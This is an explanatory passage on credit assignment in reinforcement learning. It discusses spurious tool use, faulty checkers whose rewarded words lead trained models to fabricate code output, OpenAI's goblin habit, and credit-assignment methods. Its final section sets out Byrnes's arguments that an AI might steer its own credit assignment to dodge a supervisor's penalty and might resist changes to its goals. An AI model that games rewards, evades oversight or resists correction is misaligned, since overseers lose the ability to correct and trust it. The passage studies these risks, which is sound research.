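The Pong error is also a wrong generalization. The game's programmers made the opponent follow the ball in every training game, so the agent never learned that the two could separate. The tests show that agents depend on the opponent, but not that they ignore the ball. A motionless opponent is also unfamiliar, which by itself can disrupt a neural network. To check whether unfamiliarity explains the error, researchers could make the opponent look or move strangely while keeping its paddle level with the ball.

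Researchers had earlier built games to mislead learners on purpose. In 2019, one group tested a common learning algorithm called A2C on four deceptive games. A2C reliably failed on several of them, and in different ways from programs that plan by searching ahead. Such a game might place a few coins nearby to draw the agent away from a larger reward. An agent that settles for the coins has correctly learned that they bring reward but stopped exploring too soon, like the programs that committed early to the worse of two actions. In Pong, a misleading cue arose without anyone trying to deceive the agent.

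### Searching the web because of a label

A language model that can use tools has to learn which tool suits which question, and can pick up irrelevant cues as it does. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual and 500 math questions. The model could search the web, which helps with facts, or run Python code, which helps with math. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of which tools it used.

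In one training run, Yang and colleagues put a made-up source label, "WEB_INDEX_742", on the factual questions and not on the math questions. In two others, the cue was the word "reference" in brackets or an instruction to put the final answer between tags. None of these cues indicates whether a question needs a search, but the model could earn the same rewards by searching when it saw the cue as by searching when a question asked for facts.

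To find out which the model had learned, the researchers compared how often it searched on pairs of math questions that were identical except for the cue. The source label raised the search rate from 0.9 to 40.1 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and by 19.9 percentage points on a harder set. The other two cues raised it by 7.7 to 21.7 points across the two sets. When the model had trained on the same questions without any cue, adding one at test time raised its search rate by at most 1.8 points.

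A developer who looked only at accuracy could miss this. The model got 83.0 percent of the GSM8K problems right with the source label and 84.4 percent without it. The tag instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4 to 81.6 percent. But it raised the search rate by only 9.5 points, so unnecessary searches can't explain the whole loss.

Yang and colleagues also tested the reverse by adding cues that suggest programming, such as the first line of a Python script, to the math questions and checking whether the model then ran Python on factual questions. The effect was small, at most 5.2 points, and nearly as large in a model trained without the cue, at 4.1 points. Over the 30 steps of training, the model's accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 percent on factual questions but stayed between about 45 and 50 percent on math. Yang and colleagues suggest that a cue becomes linked to a tool only if the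 model learns to use that tool well.

To test whether the programming cues were just weaker, the researchers swapped the cues, putting the programming cues on factual questions and the search cues on math questions. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the use of the unnecessary tool, across all cues and test sets.

| Tool that accompanied the cue in training | Cue suggests that tool | Cue suggests the other tool |
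|---|---|---|
| Search (accuracy improved) | 7.7 to 39.2 | 0.0 to 3.5 |
| Python (accuracy did not improve) | −0.3 to 5.2 | −1.2 to 2.2 |

The effect was large only when the cue was suggestive and the model was learning the task. Meaning also mattered for Garcia and Koelling's rats, which associated a taste with sickness and a click with pain. The rats presumably inherited their bias, while the model probably learned in pretraining that source labels go with looking things up. The evidence that the model has to master a task first is weaker. Search was always the tool it learned to use, and Python the one it didn't, so some other difference between the tools could explain the result. A longer run in which the model also got better at math would be a good test.

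Even a cue that sometimes accompanies non-factual questions can cause unnecessary searches. In a separate set of runs with the tag instruction, Yang and colleagues varied the share of cued questions that were factual. At 80 or 90 percent, the cue still raised unnecessary searches by 8 to 12 points. At 70 percent, the effect was close to zero. They trained only one model at each level, so the exact threshold may be partly due to chance.

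When only factual questions carry the cue, the error is wrong generalization, because searching whenever the cue appears fits all of the training. At 80 or 90 percent, the error is closer to misassigned credit. Some math questions then carry the cue too, so the model could learn that the cue doesn't mean a search is needed, but the reward does little to teach this. If the model searches, ignores the results and solves the problem, it earns a full point, and GRPO credits the search along with everything else in the answer.

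Yang and colleagues therefore changed the reward. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5. A correct answer with two unnecessary searches then earned zero, the same as a wrong answer with no searches. After training with this penalty, the cues raised the search rate by at most 0.3 points, and the model was about as accurate at math as when it had trained without cues.

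Yang and colleagues report the penalty's results only for math questions, where searching is never useful, so they don't establish whether the model still searched when a factual question required it. The method also depends on the judge, GPT-5 Nano. If the judge itself treated a source label as a sign that a question needs a search, it would approve the searches that the penalty is meant to prevent. And with one small model and one run per condition, the experiment can't show how often larger models learn such shortcuts from ordinary data, where nobody has planted a cue.

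### Checkers that reward a word

The reward in Yang's experiment did not depend on the cue, but a faulty checker can reward an irrelevant feature directly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this kind in a checker for decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The checker accepted every correct answer, but in some runs it also accepted any answer that contained a particular word. They trained two models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and measured the models' true accuracy on new sums.

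| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accepts only correct answers | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also accepts "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Both words made training worse, but only "python" left the models worse than they were at the start. With "Certainly", the models began with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. They could have done the same with "python", but instead they wrote Python-like code, which they couldn't run, and made up its output.

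The planted error is a faulty reward that gave points for the word "python", so training correctly credited that word. It also wrongly credited the code, which earned nothing by itself, because the code usually came with the word and the training method gives every token in an answer the same credit. The "python" runs therefore combine a faulty reward with misassigned credit, and it was the misassigned credit that ruined the arithmetic.

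To predict which words do this much harm, Egashira and colleagues define a phrase's conditional advantage. They take the untrained model's answers, score them with an accurate checker, and average the advantage over the set $S_t$ of answers that contain the phrase $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

Here $A^*(y_i)$ is how much better answer $y_i$ did than the other answers to the same question. A positive $C(t)$ means that answers with the phrase tend to be more accurate than average. The researchers then picked about 60 three-word phrases and trained a separate OLMo model for each, using a checker that accepted any answer containing that phrase. They illustrate the results with four of the phrases.

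| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread and kept accuracy low, because an answer containing the phrase earns full marks whether it is right or wrong. "Reason step by" came from the prompt's instructions, which the model learned to repeat over and over without ever reaching an answer. "Let me verify" was a slightly worse sign at first, but it was rarer, and the model learned to solve the sums without it.

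Gupta and Joshi summarize this as a loss of accuracy that follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues treat these as two separate factors, and the four examples don't fit a simple product. The product is about −0.017 for "reason step by", −0.008 for "let me verify" and +0.033 for "to the result", but accuracy is highest for "let me verify", which has the middle value.

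We can see why frequency might matter by working out how strongly the faulty checker favors a phrase. Suppose a share $f$ of the answers contain the phrase and always earn 1, while the rest are correct with probability $p$. The average reward is $f + (1-f)p$, so the phrase has an advantage of

$$1 - f - (1-f)p = (1-f)(1-p).$$

This is never negative, so training with the checker reinforces the phrase even if it accompanies bad arithmetic. With $f$ at 0.06 and $p$ at 0.2, the advantage is 0.75. If the model gets better at sums before the phrase has spread, raising $p$ to 0.9, the advantage falls to 0.09. A rare phrase may therefore fail to take hold because the model learns arithmetic first, while a common one spreads before that happens.

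A phrase that the model never produces can't spread. Egashira and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect.

The same reasoning helps explain the results when the checker accepted "python" only some of the time. If the checker accepts the word half the time and the made-up outputs are almost never correct, an answer with code earns about 0.5 on average. That is more than honest arithmetic earns until the model gets about half of its sums right. In the experiment, models trained with a 50 percent acceptance rate learned almost normally. At 80 percent, training was much slower, and the Qwen model's accuracy fell before recovering.

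The number of errors a checker makes at the start is a poor predictor of how much it will harm the model being trained. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted answers close to the correct one, and accuracy leveled off early. When the checker accepted only close answers that were too high, or only those that were too low, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse. A one-sided error probably teaches a model to aim consistently too high or too low.

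Rejecting good answers did less harm, because the models could learn to avoid whatever the checker rejected. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models then kept learning arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues also alternated between the faulty checker and an accurate one. Using the accurate checker once every ten steps mostly prevented the early leveling-off, but when the rewarded word was "python", they needed it every other step to prevent the collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded word and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The habit was then harmless, and it still earned points from the faulty checker.

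The main results held up over three runs with different random seeds and with a larger OLMo model of 32 billion parameters. But they all come from one kind of arithmetic and from errors the researchers planted. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that the errors were planted, and instead studies errors that already existed in a set of tests for code. Gupta and Joshi describe several studies of such natural errors, which can be as destructive as planted ones but aren't always. In one study, a language model acted as the judge and tended to accept answers that began like a piece of reasoning, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, faulty code tests inflated the reward during training without affecting accuracy on separate tests.

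### OpenAI's goblins

Commercial models picked up a similar habit from an accidentally faulty reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the company launched GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent.

After users noticed even more mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's responses, OpenAI found that they were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. This personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did.

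OpenAI trained a model personality with a reward for sounding nerdy. Its researchers compared answers that contained the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problem that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited, the reward tended to score the answers with these words higher. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The reward may have reflected examples of playful writing that happened to mention creatures, in which case it gave higher scores for something that often accompanied the style but wasn't the style itself.

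OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. The same network produces both sets of answers, so a change that makes goblins more likely in one can make them more likely in the other. Similarly, in Tang's mice, dopamine for one movement also strengthened movements that resembled it.

OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's outputs then strengthened the habit. Developers often take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and further train the model to imitate them. Some of these answers mentioned goblins, and OpenAI found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

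Copying alone would keep a word about as common as it was in the examples. The word keeps spreading only if the selection of examples favors answers that contain it. Suppose that answers with "goblin" are 1.5 times as likely as others to become training examples, and that each new model imitates its examples perfectly. The odds that an answer contains "goblin" then rise by half in every round. Even with this modest preference, a word that starts in one answer in a thousand would be in about one in 18 after ten rounds.

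The goblins involve all three kinds of error to some degree. The reward was faulty because OpenAI wanted a playful style but the reward favored particular words. The spread to ordinary answers is loosely a wrong generalization, since the model carried the habit into a setting where nobody had rewarded it. If developers reused an answer for training because it was helpful, and the model also learned to imitate its mention of a goblin, that mention got credit that belonged to the rest of the answer. This last explanation is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't report how it chose the reused answers.

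OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit these mentions.

The rise in GPT-5.5 fits OpenAI's explanation, since that model's training data contained creature words. But OpenAI doesn't report comparing the original model with one trained without the Nerdy reward or without the reused answers. Some other part of training could have encouraged creature words both with and without the Nerdy instructions. The 76.2 percent figure is the share of datasets in which the reward favored creature words, and it doesn't show how strongly the reward favored them.

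## Methods for assigning credit to the right action

OpenAI could have tested its explanation for the goblins by training a second model without the Nerdy reward and counting the goblins again. Changing one thing and watching what happens is the most direct way to find a cause. A learner that can't do this has to estimate what would have happened from past experience, a model of its surroundings or extra samples.

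### Leaving out the suspected cause

The rat with the humming feeder could have pressed its lever at random, regardless of the hum, and found out that the lever did nothing. Researchers call this kind of test an intervention.

*Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) describes an agent that runs tests of this kind on its own beliefs. The agent lived in a small grid game, where its health fell at every step unless it ate. It could also collect keys, each of which opened one chest and earned a reward. In two of the three layouts, the agent usually had a key when it ate. Because the game sometimes showed food where there was none, seeing food while holding a key predicted a rise in health better than seeing food alone. As a result, the agent's causal model wrongly included keys as a cause of better health.

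The method starts with a record of play, reduced to a few features such as health and the number of keys. It fits a linear model that predicts each feature from the features one step earlier, and treats large weights as causes. It then gives the agent a new reward for finding evidence against the model. In one version, if the model claims that feature $f_i$ raises feature $f_j$, the new reward is

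$$R = f_i - f_j,$$

so the agent earns the most when the supposed cause is high and the supposed effect is low. In another, the reward is the size of the model's prediction errors. Successful agents spent their key on a chest and then ate without one. Their health rose anyway, and a model fitted to this new experience no longer needed keys to predict health.

In the third layout, the game placed items at random, so the false correlation disappeared without any special effort. In the other two layouts, agents that moved at random or played for the game's own reward almost never learned the right model. Agents that intervened learned it more often. Rewarding prediction errors worked best, because the other versions first had to choose which suspected link to test, and they stopped finding good tests as the game got more complicated.

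Volodin and colleagues chose the features by hand, so the agent began with a short list of possible causes that included the right one. Even so, the experiments took 8,000 rounds of play in one layout and 50,000 in the other. The researchers also measured whether the causal model was correct, not whether the agent played better. An agent rewarded for prediction errors could also waste time on random events, because those never become predictable.

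### Why more data may not help

An agent that acts at random will eventually try everything. Volodin and colleagues prove that a long enough record of its actions will settle any question about causes if some causal model fits the world perfectly. If every model makes some errors, the best-fitting one is whichever does well in common situations. Suppose the agent can reach the situation that would reveal the true cause only by choosing correctly between two actions 20 times in a row. Acting at random, it will get there about once in a million attempts, too rarely to affect the model much.

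A record can also leave out something important, and Zhang proves that it may then not show whether an action helps or hurts. For example, suppose a light comes on at random above one of two levers. A rat always presses the lit lever and always gets a pellet, but the record lists only the presses and the pellets. In one possible chamber, the left lever always gives a pellet and the right one does so only when lit. In another, the levers are reversed. A rat that ignored the light would get half a pellet more per press, on average, from the left lever in the first chamber and from the right lever in the second. But the records from the two chambers look the same, however long they get. Pressing the left lever once while it is unlit would show which chamber the rat is in.

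Zhang applies this to language models that use tools. A log of what the model read and wrote may omit the state of a website or file that affected both the model's choice and the result.

### Credit in hindsight

A counterfactual question is about a particular past event. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of whether a sailor who ate meat and got scurvy would have stayed well if he had eaten fruit. We can't go back and change what he ate, so we have to estimate the answer.

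Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, proposed making such estimates by working back from the outcome. The agent trains a second model to guess which action it took earlier, given what happened later. If knowing the outcome doesn't improve the guess, the action probably had nothing to do with it. In 2023, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, developed this into Counterfactual Contribution Analysis, or COCOA. For an outcome $u$ that happens at most once, its central formula is

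$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{p(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)} - 1 = \frac{P(u\mid s,a)}{P(u\mid s)} - 1.$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, and $p(a\mid s,u)$ is the probability that it chose $a$ given that $u$ came later. The two fractions are equal by Bayes' rule. The agent multiplies each later reward by $w$ to get the credit for each action.

Suppose an agent at the start of a corridor takes a key 20 percent of the time and leaves it otherwise. It goes on to reach a treasure worth 1 in 90 percent of attempts with the key and 15 percent without it. The overall chance of treasure is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.15 = 0.30$, and 60 percent of treasures follow taking the key. So

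$$w(\text{take}) = \frac{0.6}{0.2} - 1 = 2, \qquad w(\text{leave}) = \frac{0.4}{0.8} - 1 = -0.5.$$

Averaged over all attempts, taking the key gets $0.30 \times 2 = 0.6$ in credit, which equals its advantage, $0.9 - 0.3$. If the agent also finds apples along the way, equally often with and without the key, then finding an apple doesn't indicate whether it took the key, so $w$ is zero and taking the key gets no credit for apples.

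COCOA's formula gives credit to every action, including those the agent didn't take. If the agent leaves the key and reaches the treasure by luck, the ordinary policy gradient without a baseline makes leaving the key more likely, whereas COCOA makes taking it more likely because the agent reaches the treasure more often with the key.

But the agent has to learn these probabilities from its own experience. If its only treasure so far came without the key, a model fitted to that experience will estimate that treasure never follows taking the key. Then $w(\text{take})$ is −1, and the agent assigns negative credit to taking the key. Bad luck at the beginning can therefore still mislead an agent that uses hindsight.

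### Which outcome to look back from

The main version of the 2019 method worked backward from the situation in which a reward arrived, rather than from the reward itself. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested it on small tasks, averaging 100 runs of each. In one, the agent walked along a chain toward a goal and could take a shortcut at any step. It was quicker to learn to take the shortcut than an ordinary policy gradient learner. The method was especially helpful when the agent rarely tried the shortcut, because the agent could also learn about the shortcut from attempts that didn't use it. In another task, only the first choice mattered, and the agent received random rewards before seeing the result of that choice. This noise affected the method less than it did the alternatives.

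Meulemans and colleagues found that looking back from situations has a flaw, because situations usually include irrelevant details, such as whether an agent that finds an apple is also carrying a key. If the agent in the corridor finds an apple while carrying the key, it must have taken the key earlier, so $p$ is 1 and $w$ is $1/0.2 - 1 = 4$. Taking the key then gets credit equal to four times the apple's reward. If the agent finds an apple without the key, $w$ for taking the key is −1. These errors cancel on average, since $0.2 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 1 = 0$, but they make learning noisier. If every sequence of actions leads to a different situation, the method is no better than the ordinary policy gradient without a baseline.

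COCOA avoids most of this by looking back from the size of the reward, or from features that predict it. Meulemans and colleagues put the key 100 steps from the treasure, with apples of varying value in between. COCOA learned to collect the key faster than the other methods, while the 2019 method improved little on the ordinary policy gradient. COCOA's performance also stayed fairly stable as they lengthened the corridor. When they gave some apples the same value as the treasure, the version that used only reward size got worse because it couldn't distinguish the two, while the version that used learned features still could.

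Despite its name, COCOA estimates the average effect of an action, not what would have happened on a particular occasion with the same luck. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest the stricter kind of counterfactual as future work. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already taken a step toward it by letting the baseline use information about what happened later, so that the baseline can subtract some of the effect of luck as well as the average reward.

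### What followed COCOA

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, show that COCOA still gives actions credit for some rewards that came by luck. It applies hindsight only to later rewards, and gives an action full credit for any immediate reward. They tested this with a 50-step task in which the first action determines a final reward of +0.02 or −0.02, and no later action has any effect. At every other step, the agent randomly gets −0.08 or +0.12. COCOA learned much more slowly than their own method, which also applies hindsight to immediate rewards, even though both had a perfect hindsight model.

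A simpler test shows how much noise this can remove. One of two actions gives an average reward of 0.5 and the other −0.5, but the rewards for each action have a standard deviation of 5. If the agent chooses the actions equally often, a reward of 5 is only slightly more likely to follow the better one, so a perfect hindsight model puts the chance that the agent took that action at about 55 percent. After such a reward, the new method therefore changes the policy only about a tenth as much as COCOA would. Over 1,000 trials, Ramesh and colleagues found that the variance of the changes was 0.11 with their method and 5.99 with COCOA.

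These advantages depend on the task. In a game of catching a falling fruit, Ramesh and colleagues froze the agent's paddle early, so that its last useful move came long before the catch, and added random rewards in between. When the random rewards were large, their method did well, while an ordinary learner with a value function failed almost completely. When they were small, the ordinary learner did best at nearly every delay. The ordinary learner also learned to balance a pole slightly faster, and it did far better than all the hindsight methods at landing a simulated spacecraft. The landing reward combines speed, tilt and contact with the ground, and Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this made it hard to tell which action had earned the reward.

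The hindsight model also becomes outdated whenever the agent changes its behavior. In the corridor, 60 percent of treasures follow taking the key when the agent takes it 20 percent of the time. If the agent takes it half the time, the figure rises to about 86 percent. So the agent has to keep retraining the model on recent experience and can't easily reuse old records. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) instead identifies the important steps by counting how often events occur, which makes the test exact but limits it to simpler settings.

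*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) assigns credit by simulating a finished attempt again with some of the agent's actions replaced by others it might have taken. The simulation keeps the real attempt's random outcomes as long as the two attempts match, and draws new ones where they differ. The method repeats this with different sets of actions and divides the change in reward among the actions.

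Considering sets of actions matters when either of two actions would have produced the result alone. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits each language model in a team by comparing the team's reward with and without it. If two models can each solve a problem alone, removing either one leaves the reward unchanged, so neither gets credit. Averaging each model's contribution over all possible sets of teammates would give each half the credit.

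Li and colleagues report that their method learned faster than earlier ones in small test environments, some of which the earlier methods failed to solve. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between two branches. On the first, its last action determines whether it gets a reward, and on the second, a coin toss does. Their method gives the last action no credit for a lucky toss. It also gives more credit for choosing the first branch when the agent's last action then earns the reward. This extra credit is more debatable, because if the agent's last action is random, both branches give the same reward on average. The first branch becomes the better choice only once the agent has learned what to do there. The method also needs an accurate simulation of events that never happened, which may be available for a game but rarely is elsewhere.

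### Restarting an answer partway through

With a language model, researchers can return to the middle of an answer and have the model continue it again. In 2024 Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues used this in a method called VinePPO. At several points in an answer, the model writes a few new continuations, and the share that end correctly is the estimated value $\hat V$ of that point. The credit for a step is the change in value across it:

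$$\hat A = \hat V(\text{after the step}) - \hat V(\text{before the step}).$$

Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of solving a problem. It makes an algebra mistake, which lowers the chance to 30 percent, and then corrects it, which raises the chance to 70 percent. The mistake gets a credit of −0.3 and the correction gets +0.4. GRPO would give both the same credit. An opening such as "Great question" gets about zero if it doesn't affect the result.

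Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO, which uses a learned value function to evaluate each token. They found that this value function was poor at identifying the best of several possible steps. VinePPO did better on two sets of math problems and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, although each round of training took longer.

The extra samples take a lot of computation when answers are long. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, averages about 23,000 tokens per answer on difficult competition problems. If we stop every 1,000 tokens and sample nine continuations from each stopping point, we get 207 continuations, each about half the length of the original answer on average. Assigning credit within one answer then takes roughly 2.4 million extra tokens.

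Nine continuations also give an imprecise estimate. If a step raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 percent, its credit should be 0.1, but the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.24, so the step will get blame instead of credit about a quarter of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 would take about 200 continuations at each point. Individual errors matter less because training averages over many answers, but they still bring back some of the noise that finer credit was supposed to remove.

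Later methods try to use fewer samples. In 2025 Yiran Guo and colleagues divided answers into longer segments and arranged the continuations in a tree, so that several estimates could share the same samples. They reported gains of 7 to 11 points over GRPO on MATH-500 when answers could be at most 2,000 or 4,000 tokens long. The same year, Lang Feng and colleagues avoided extra samples by finding situations that several attempts at a task had in common, such as the same web page, and comparing what the model did next in each attempt. They reported gains over GRPO of more than 12 percent on simulated household tasks and 9 percent on online shopping, with almost no added time. Their method works only if different attempts reach the same situation, which rarely happens in free-form writing.

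By July 2026, Zhang had found 56 methods for assigning credit in language models. The survey doesn't rank them because the papers differ too much for their results to be comparable. The methods' own developers reported the gains above, which may not carry over to other models or tasks.

Restarting also has to recreate the original situation. Zhang proves that comparing two actions from the same restored state gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them, as long as everything afterward follows the same rules. But putting the same text back into a model doesn't restore everything about the original run, and can add noise. If an agent has edited files or sent an email, its surroundings have to be restored too, and a sent email can't be undone. Zhang recommends repeating the same restart several times to measure how much the results differ when nothing has changed.

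### Judging each step

A process reward model is a language model that scores each step of an answer. Unlike VinePPO, it doesn't require generating new continuations from each step. Developers usually train it on steps that people or other models have labeled as right or wrong. The penalty on unnecessary web searches in Yang's experiment used a similar judge.

These judges make their own mistakes, partly because their training data contains errors. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20 percent of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a widely used collection of labeled steps. A judge can also learn to score reasoning by how it sounds. In one study they describe, a model trained with GRPO earned increasingly high scores from such a judge, but 43 percent of the gain disappeared when the researchers reworded its answers.

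When only the final answer is rewarded, the reward may be accurate, but the learner has to work out which steps earned it. Having a judge score every step tells the learner what each score is for, but the scores themselves may be wrong. For example, if the judge gives higher scores to steps containing a phrase such as "let me verify", the learner correctly credits the phrase and uses it more, whether or not it verifies anything.

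In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a small model's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 71 to 31 percent when the judge's score replaced the check of the final answer. Using the judge only for questions on which every answer in the group was wrong avoided this problem. GRPO otherwise gets no training signal from those questions, and the judge's score can't outweigh a correct answer because the group doesn't contain one.

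Judges also tend to get worse during training, as do hindsight models. A judge trained in advance has learned from one model's answers, and Gupta and Joshi report a case in which such a judge lost accuracy as the model it was scoring changed.

If a developer gives a point for every sound step, a model can increase its total reward by writing more steps. Rewarding each step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success, as VinePPO does, removes this incentive, because the changes add up to the final result minus the starting estimate, however many steps there are.

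### What each method requires

| Method | What it needs | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Freedom to try the alternative | A cause that nobody thought to vary |
| Hindsight credit | Enough recent experience to train an accurate model | Early luck, or rewards with several causes |
| Simulated alternatives | A simulator or an accurate model of the environment | Mistakes in the simulation |
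| Restarting partway | Extra computation and exact restarts | Too few samples, or surroundings that have changed |
| Step-level judges | A trained judge and labeled steps | Wording that the judge favors |

Intervention gives the most direct evidence, but it may be dangerous or impossible. Someone who suspects that a mushroom made them sick can't safely test this by eating another. An agent playing Pong can't move the opponent's paddle away from the ball, so it can't learn by experiment that the two can move independently. Someone would have to change the game itself, because the opponent would still follow the ball if the game were restarted from the middle.

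A language model writing a proof is a much easier case because its text is easy to restore and a wrong step harms no one. The main limit is computation, so restarts are a reasonable choice for short answers. For long tasks with tools, comparing similar attempts takes less computation, and a step-level judge may be the only practical source of detailed feedback. In that case, it would be sensible to compare some of the judge's scores with the results of actual restarts.

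None of these methods corrects a faulty reward. Suppose a checker accepts any answer that contains the word "python", as in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Once the model has written the word, every continuation gets the full reward, so VinePPO would give the word a large credit and everything after it none. This would improve on sharing the credit with the useless code that follows. But correct arithmetic after the word would get no credit either, and the model would still learn to write the word more often. OpenAI found its faulty reward by comparing the scores of answers with and without goblins, which tests the reward rather than the model's actions.

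Even when training strengthens exactly the right step in one answer, it can change what the model writes in others, much as the goblins spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions. Finding these changes requires testing the model on tasks outside its training.

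## What misassigned credit could do to the goals of advanced AI

Developers who find a bad habit in a model, such as the goblins, can try to train it away. A mistaken goal could be harder to remove, because an agent that plans ahead can work to protect its goals. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that credit assignment also produces goals, because an agent comes to want whatever got the credit for its rewards.

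In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2026) asks how designers could give brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) the goals they intend, and writes that nobody knows, himself included. By brain-like AGI he means an AI that learns and plans in roughly the way a human brain does. Nobody has built such a system yet.

### How credit becomes a goal

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes two simultaneous kinds of learning. One updates the agent's model of the world from what it observes, and the other updates its desires from its rewards. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda teaches someone a fact without changing what they want. If they try a new activity and love it, they now want to do it again. In an AI, the second kind of learning would change the value function, which scores the plans the agent thinks of and so determines which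 ones it carries out.

The value function can only score concepts the agent has already learned, such as "football". Byrnes points out that a person can't like a pattern they have never conceived of, even if they would enjoy it, so they can't plan to bring it about. When a reward arrives, some of the agent's concepts gain value. Byrnes thinks that, to a first approximation, the thought active at that moment gets the credit. If someone bites into an unfamiliar cake and it tastes sweet, the thought of eating that cake gains value, and later the idea of the cake is enough to tempt them.

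Credit assignment goes wrong when the active thought isn't about the real cause. Someone who wins a prize may credit their hard work and skill, or their lucky underwear. Byrnes also retells a story by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love. That evening she discovered she was coming down with the flu.

Credit can also turn a means into an end. When Byrnes got his first smartphone, he would take it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while he was reaching for it without knowing why. The reaching had gained value of its own. Similarly, an AI that often got rewards after acquiring money or computing power might come to pursue them for their own sake.

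What an agent learns to avoid depends on exactly when blame is assigned. Suppose somebody punches a man in the back while he is walking down the street and thinking about last night's television show. If his brain blamed whatever he was thinking at the instant of the pain, he would come to dread the show. Byrnes believes that the brain mostly avoids this by turning attention to the pain before assigning blame, though the show may still get a little of it.

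An eligibility trace credits an action according to how recently it happened, but a thought can be about something that happened hours ago. An agent that is thinking about the real cause of a reward when the reward arrives can therefore credit that cause after a long delay, but it will credit a wrong cause just as readily if it is thinking about that instead.

### Why the wrong concept gets the credit

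If Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, Byrnes expects the victim to feel nervous around Jessa afterward. The victim was thinking about the person who threw the punch, and at the right moment, but believed she was Jessa.

Even if an agent identifies everyone correctly, several concepts may fit the same rewards. If an AI has received a penalty for every lie so far, it could have learned that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad. It could also have learned to value reward itself, which fits any history of rewards. These lessons would lead to different behavior only in new situations. Byrnes argues that this ambiguity is a severe problem for an intelligent agent, because such an agent will keep coming up with plans unlike anything it has tried. Its value function can score such a plan only by matching parts of it to older thoughts.

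An agent may also lack the right concept when it receives a reward. If it starts with no concepts, it can't credit its first rewards to honesty or helpfulness. If its designers reward it for helping people before it has any idea what people want, it may instead credit the smiles and thanks that usually come with the reward. Once the smiles and thanks predict the reward well, little prediction error is left, so the idea of helping gains little value when the agent forms it. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" and compares it to blocking, an effect that Kamin found in rats.

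An agent might influence its own credit assignment. Byrnes can't cry at will, but he can bring on a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. He thinks an agent that understands itself well enough could change its values in a similarly indirect way, by thinking the right thoughts at the right time. For example, an AI that likes cutting corners and expects a penalty for it could concentrate on its supervisor's visit when the penalty comes, so that it associates the penalty with the visit instead of with cutting corners. An AI might also be able to edit its own code, which is much easier than changing a human brain through surgery.

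An agent has a reason to resist a change in its desires if the change would get in the way of what it wants now. Byrnes imagines a man leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who is offered a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. He refuses it because he would stop campaigning if he took it. Byrnes expects most advanced agents to resist changes to their goals for the same reason, but he doesn't consider it inevitable. People often welcome the ways their desires change as they get older.

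### Would experience correct the mistake?

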